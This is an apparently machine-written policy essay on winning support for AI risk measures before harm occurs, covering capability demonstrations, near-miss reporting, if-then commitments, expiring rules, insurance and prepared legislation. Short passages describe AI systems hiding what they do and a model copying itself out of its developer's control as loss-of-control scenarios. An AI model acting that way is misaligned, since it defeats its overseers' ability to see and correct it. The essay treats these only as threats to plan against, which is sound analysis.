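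The expected benefit of a measure is its chance of adoption multiplied by what it would achieve. Suppose a measure would remove half of a risk but has only a 5% chance of adoption. Better analysis could at most double what it achieves, by finding a way to remove the whole risk, while better politics could make adoption up to twenty times as likely. When a good measure has little support, a campaigner may therefore be able to add more than another analyst.

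This reasoning works best for cheap measures, which are worth adopting across a wide range of estimates of the risk. Legislators have better reason to disagree about a very expensive measure, and they will not learn from more campaigning whether the danger is likely enough to justify it. Campaigners can also win a badly designed rule, such as one with the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for testing.

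Analysis can be just as ineffective on its own, as the Reactor Safety Study was in the years before Three Mile Island. The objection is a good reason to move people and money from analysis to persuasion when a sound proposal already exists, but not to stop analysing dangers for which nobody has one yet.

### When experience is the better teacher

Risk analysis deserves priority when the first serious accident could be irreversible, when people can learn about the danger without causing it, and when some available measure would reduce the risk enough to justify its drawbacks. Mirror bacteria meet these conditions fairly well, because an escape might be permanent, researchers can study harmless mirror molecules instead, and a ban would have few drawbacks.

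Learning from experience is better when early harms are small and visible, people can stop, and tests would miss many problems. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers can switch it off the same afternoon. Its customers will also ask questions no tester would have thought of, so a long delay before release would cost money and teach the shop little.

Many uses of AI fall between these cases. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up AI even after teachers found that students were learning less. A trial in a few schools would expose some of the harm while other schools could still refuse AI. Gans finds this kind of limited use worthwhile.

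It is harder to tell whether developers of the most capable AI agents can rely on learning from experience. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack that its isolation was too weak, and the damage was small enough to repair. But it could not have known beforehand that the damage would be small. A developer can reasonably learn from experience as long as it has good evidence that the next failure will also be recoverable, and producing that evidence is part of risk analysis.

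## What can win support before the harm occurs?

Advocates who cannot point to victims can look for other evidence that sceptics will accept, or reduce what opponents stand to lose. In the spring of 2026, one company's demonstration moved the US government further than years of forecasts had.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching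 the flaw. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic gave access to its model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The organisations were to find and repair flaws before other developers' models became equally skilled.

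Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of major banks to an urgent meeting the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting, according to Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay's (2026) *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*. Anthropic's Mythos model also prompted White House officials to speed up their existing work on AI policy, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

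The resulting order almost failed. The White House cancelled the signing on 21 May about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned President Trump that morning. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, although the draft only asked developers to cooperate voluntarily.

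The revised order that Trump signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking capabilities. The National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to software flaws, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

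This changed little for developers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that most of the large ones had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. But to make testing compulsory, a government would first need a way to tell when a model is dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order starts building one.

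### Why the demonstration persuaded people

Specialists had expected something like Mythos. Dean Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the model was about on trend for its size and computing power, and that people had forecast such hacking skills for years. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which discussed the problem, so officials already had the forecast when they summoned the banks.

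They had previously lacked evidence that outsiders could check. Sceptics can dispute a forecast indefinitely, but OpenBSD's maintainers could inspect the faulty code, and they repaired it. More evidence came in July, when the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reported that new AI models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

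Mythos also made it clear who was likely to suffer. The people an anticipatory policy would save usually don't know who they are, but a bank knows it depends on software and has plenty of money to protect. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that the danger to payment systems helped trigger Bessent's concern.

Anthropic gave up sales by holding back its Mythos model, which made its warning more believable than if it had lost nothing by giving it. Some people still doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, and calling a product too powerful to sell is also good advertising. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

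But cybercrime already had victims, and Anthropic estimated that it costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide. Officials only had to believe that a familiar harm could become much more common, which is easier than believing in a harm that has never happened. So the Mythos case is weaker evidence that a demonstration would persuade governments that people could lose control of AI.

Some dangers are also impossible to demonstrate safely. Nobody should build a mirror bacterium to prove that it can escape the immune system. AI developers usually choose what to show, and officials may be unable to check it. The Federal Reserve warned banks about Anthropic's Mythos model but had no access to it for at least three months afterward, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

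People can also draw the opposite conclusion from a demonstration. In the same announcement, Anthropic called the new hacking skills another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA crew flying to Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

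The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

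Near misses provide evidence much faster than disasters do. Suppose an industry has 20 near misses a year and one disaster for every 500 near misses, or about one disaster every 25 years. If the danger doubles, the industry will have about 40 near misses in the next year, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A regulator who counts only disasters might take decades to notice the change.

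The airline reporting system was set up in response to 92 deaths. American airlines have had far fewer fatal crashes since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and warning instruments also improved, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from the reports.

Existing AI reporting schemes give developers less reason to be candid than pilots have. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, but it gives a developer that admits a mistake far less protection than a pilot gets. It also requires reports of stolen or uncontrolled models only after someone is hurt. Independent databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they miss most of what happens inside companies.

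Better information sharing could prevent some repeated mistakes. The Singapore Consensus finds that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and it prioritizes shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

Copying aviation's incident reporting would still be difficult. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so removing a company's name from a report would not hide its identity for long. Pilots and controllers also have standard terms for what went wrong, but AI developers can disagree about whether a model's behaviour counts as an incident.

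The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) proposes a common scale with five levels of severity. At level 3, several warning signs may have appeared together, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, for example because the system is hiding what it does. A scale like this could help officials decide when to step in, though someone would still have to judge which level a real case had reached.

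Reporting also fails if nobody reads the reports, or if the public takes a company's honest reporting as a sign that it is more dangerous than the others. A developer that reports 50 near misses may just be looking harder than one that reports none.

### Promises that depend on a warning sign

Legislators often reject an expensive rule because they doubt that the danger will ever arise. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that legislators and AI companies instead agree on what to do if it does. His main example is an AI model that could guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a model gains that ability, its developer must ensure that users cannot easily get such help from it. The developer must also test for the ability regularly to know when the commitment applies.

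A promise to adopt a measure only if it becomes necessary can win support from legislators who disagree about how likely the danger is. Suppose the measure would cost $100 billion. A legislator who sees a 0.1% chance of needing it expects the promise to cost $100 million on average. One who sees a 10% chance expects it to cost $10 billion, but she also expects a much larger benefit, so both can support the promise.

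Anthropic published the best-known set of if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025, the company added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as the policy required. This is some evidence that such commitments can work. The safeguards cost money, but Anthropic could still sell the model.

The same policy also made the much more demanding promise that Anthropic would pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

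Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors moved ahead. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger line, and that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards without government help. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

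These reasons are serious, because a pause by one company may reduce the total risk very little if less careful rivals take over the work. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, the group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, told *Time* that the change suggested safety methods were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

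The promise had also become far more expensive to keep. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $100 million at the end of 2023, or roughly $8 million a month. By February 2026 it was $14 billion, or almost $1.2 billion a month. If a one-month pause would cost the company a month's revenue, and breaking its word would cost it $500 million in lost trust, it would keep the promise at its 2023 revenue but break it at its 2026 revenue, even if its managers' values had not changed.

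A real pause would cost less than a full month's revenue, because the company could keep selling its existing models, but the cost would still have grown with the business. Greater capability makes a model more valuable to sell and also triggers the promise to pause. A developer is therefore likely to have to keep its promise when it would gain the most by breaking it.

One solution is a penalty that grows with the business. If Anthropic had deposited 10% of its yearly revenue, it would have risked $10 million in 2023 and $1.4 billion in 2026, each more than a month's revenue at the time. A law could have the same effect and would also bind competitors, which would answer Kaplan's objection, at least within one country.

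*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies could lose a deposit if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met.

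Mengesha expects resistance because vague promises leave managers free to respond to competition and preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators. A badly chosen trigger can also set off repeated false alarms, which create pressure to relax it. But leaving the danger line vague can discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. The registry is only a proposal, so nobody knows whether companies would file honest plans.

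### Rules with an end date

A legislator who fears a false alarm may accept a rule that expires. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage a year if the danger is real, but there is a 90% chance that the danger is imaginary. Three years of research would show whether it is real, but repealing a permanent rule would take 20 years.

| Type of rule | Expected cost if the danger is imaginary | Expected net gain if it is real | Total |
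|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0 |
| Expires after three years, and always renewed if the danger is real | $2.7 billion | $18 billion | +$15.3 billion |
| Expires after three years, with a 30% chance of not being renewed even if the danger is real | $2.7 billion | $13.4 billion | +$10.7 billion |

The figures in the middle columns already allow for the 90% and 10% chances. The permanent rule is barely worth having, but the temporary one is clearly worthwhile, even if legislators sometimes misjudge whether to renew it. The temporary rule's value depends on someone paying for the three years of research, because without it legislators will know no more when they decide on renewal than they did when they passed the rule.

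End dates have helped controversial laws pass, but not all of those laws have ended on schedule. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In 2002 it created a terrorism insurance programme to last about three years, and it has repeatedly extended the programme, most recently to the end of 2027. Congress let a ten-year ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004.

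Insurers and property owners wanted the terrorism programme and could lobby for it. An anticipatory rule on AI would have fewer organised defenders, and if it worked, there would be no damage to justify keeping it. Legislators could make the rule less likely to lapse by setting a fixed review date, after which it stays in force unless they vote to repeal it. But a rule based on a false alarm would then be harder to end. An end date also does little to reduce costs for a company that must spend most of the money to comply at the start, such as one that has to rebuild its data centres.

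### Making developers insure against disaster

Insurance makes a company pay now for a loss that might happen later. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making frontier AI developers pay for certain catastrophes even if nobody can prove they were careless, and requiring them to carry insurance. Liability alone would not be enough, because a company can go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, but an insurer would still charge them for the risk.

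Insurers would have their own reasons to reduce the risk. Trout expects them to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Nuclear insurers already employ engineers to inspect power plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body for American utilities, also inspects its members. It once took warnings that a utility's managers had ignored to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

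The nuclear precedent is less encouraging for efforts to act before harm occurs. Utilities founded that institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The 1957 liability cap also left the government to pay most of the claims after a severe accident.

Congress later moved much of this burden to the industry. After a serious accident at any American reactor, the owners of all the others must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. But the Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at around ten times that amount, so the public would still bear most of a loss on that scale.

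Limits on liability weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a $10 trillion AI disaster, and the developer's insurance pays at most $200 billion, a limit Trout mentions as possible. The expected insured loss is $200 million a year. A developer that halves the risk might save $100 million a year in premiums, while society's expected loss falls by $5 billion a year. Trout thinks a much higher limit would make premiums so expensive that developers would do less, rather than take more care. The public might want developers to do less of the most dangerous activities.

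Insurers must also be willing to sell the insurance. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business cover. If lawmakers require insurance that nobody sells, they effectively ban the activity, unless the government provides the cover itself. Insurance also cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout does not claim that insurance could replace regulation.

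### Acting before the money is spent

Restrictions cost less before companies have built anything. That stage has passed for AI in general, but new projects start every year. A legislature could set conditions for the next generation of data centres before companies sign contracts. Developers could also negotiate the right to suspend payments for computing power during a government-ordered pause. Suppliers would charge for that right, but it would reduce a developer's losses from obeying the order.

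A technology's harms are hard to predict early on, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, so advocates who go to legislators early will raise some false alarms, and each one makes the next warning less persuasive. Early conditions therefore win support most readily when they are easy to remove.

### Having a draft ready

If advocates have missed the chance to act early, they can prepare for the next event that gets politicians' attention, though they cannot reliably predict which event that will be. Simon MacDougall, a privacy specialist quoted in *AI risks are here* (Bracy 2026), said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought that timing, public pressure, the media and the way events combine all mattered. But a draft law can remain available for years, as the American drug bill of 1933 did.

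The Patriot Act shows why having proposals ready can be both effective and dangerous. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress acted that quickly partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of the new powers for years. Some had little to do with terrorism, and investigators later used the act's power to search homes without immediate notice mostly in drug cases. When an event creates demand for new policy, it helps whoever has a draft ready, whether or not the draft fits the event. The AI Kill Switch Act, with its exception for testing, is a milder example.

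Having no plan can be worse. In May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, and would probably go too far. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer.

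According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the weakness was narrow and no worse than those of other models already on sale. Allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in their critical systems also lost access. By late June the government had apparently also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had in practice become compulsory approval.

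The officials may have been right to worry, since a government cannot always wait for a full investigation. But the June order had given agencies 60 days to design the framework, so there was no agreed way yet to test the claim, and a measure aimed at foreign users cut off everyone.

Drafters can guard against some of these mistakes before an incident makes people angry. They can check a bill against several imagined incidents, including an escape during a test and an attack by an unreleased model. Mengesha's registry would give them scenarios to use. They can also put an end date on emergency powers and write the reporting rules so that those rules can pass separately if the stricter parts fail.

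Advocates who have prepared for an incident may be tempted to treat every ambiguous event as the one they predicted. If they exaggerate a minor failure, people may listen that time but not believe them when a serious failure occurs. Deciding in advance which events would count as warnings makes it harder to exaggerate.

| Approach | Obstacle it addresses | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating a capability | Sceptics have nothing they can check | Lost sales if the developer holds a model back |
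| Reporting incidents and near misses | There are too few disasters to learn from | Staff time, embarrassment and possible legal trouble |
| If-then commitments | People disagree about whether the danger will arise | Low at first, but possibly enormous when the promise falls due |
| End dates and reviews | A false alarm could leave a bad rule in place for decades | The full cost of the rule, but for a limited time |
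| Compulsory insurance | Developers do not pay for most of the harm they risk | Yearly premiums and inspections |
| Acting before investment | Companies have money and contracts to protect | Lost opportunities, but little wasted construction |
| Preparing legislation | Political attention fades before anyone can write a careful law | None until the law passes, then whatever it requires |
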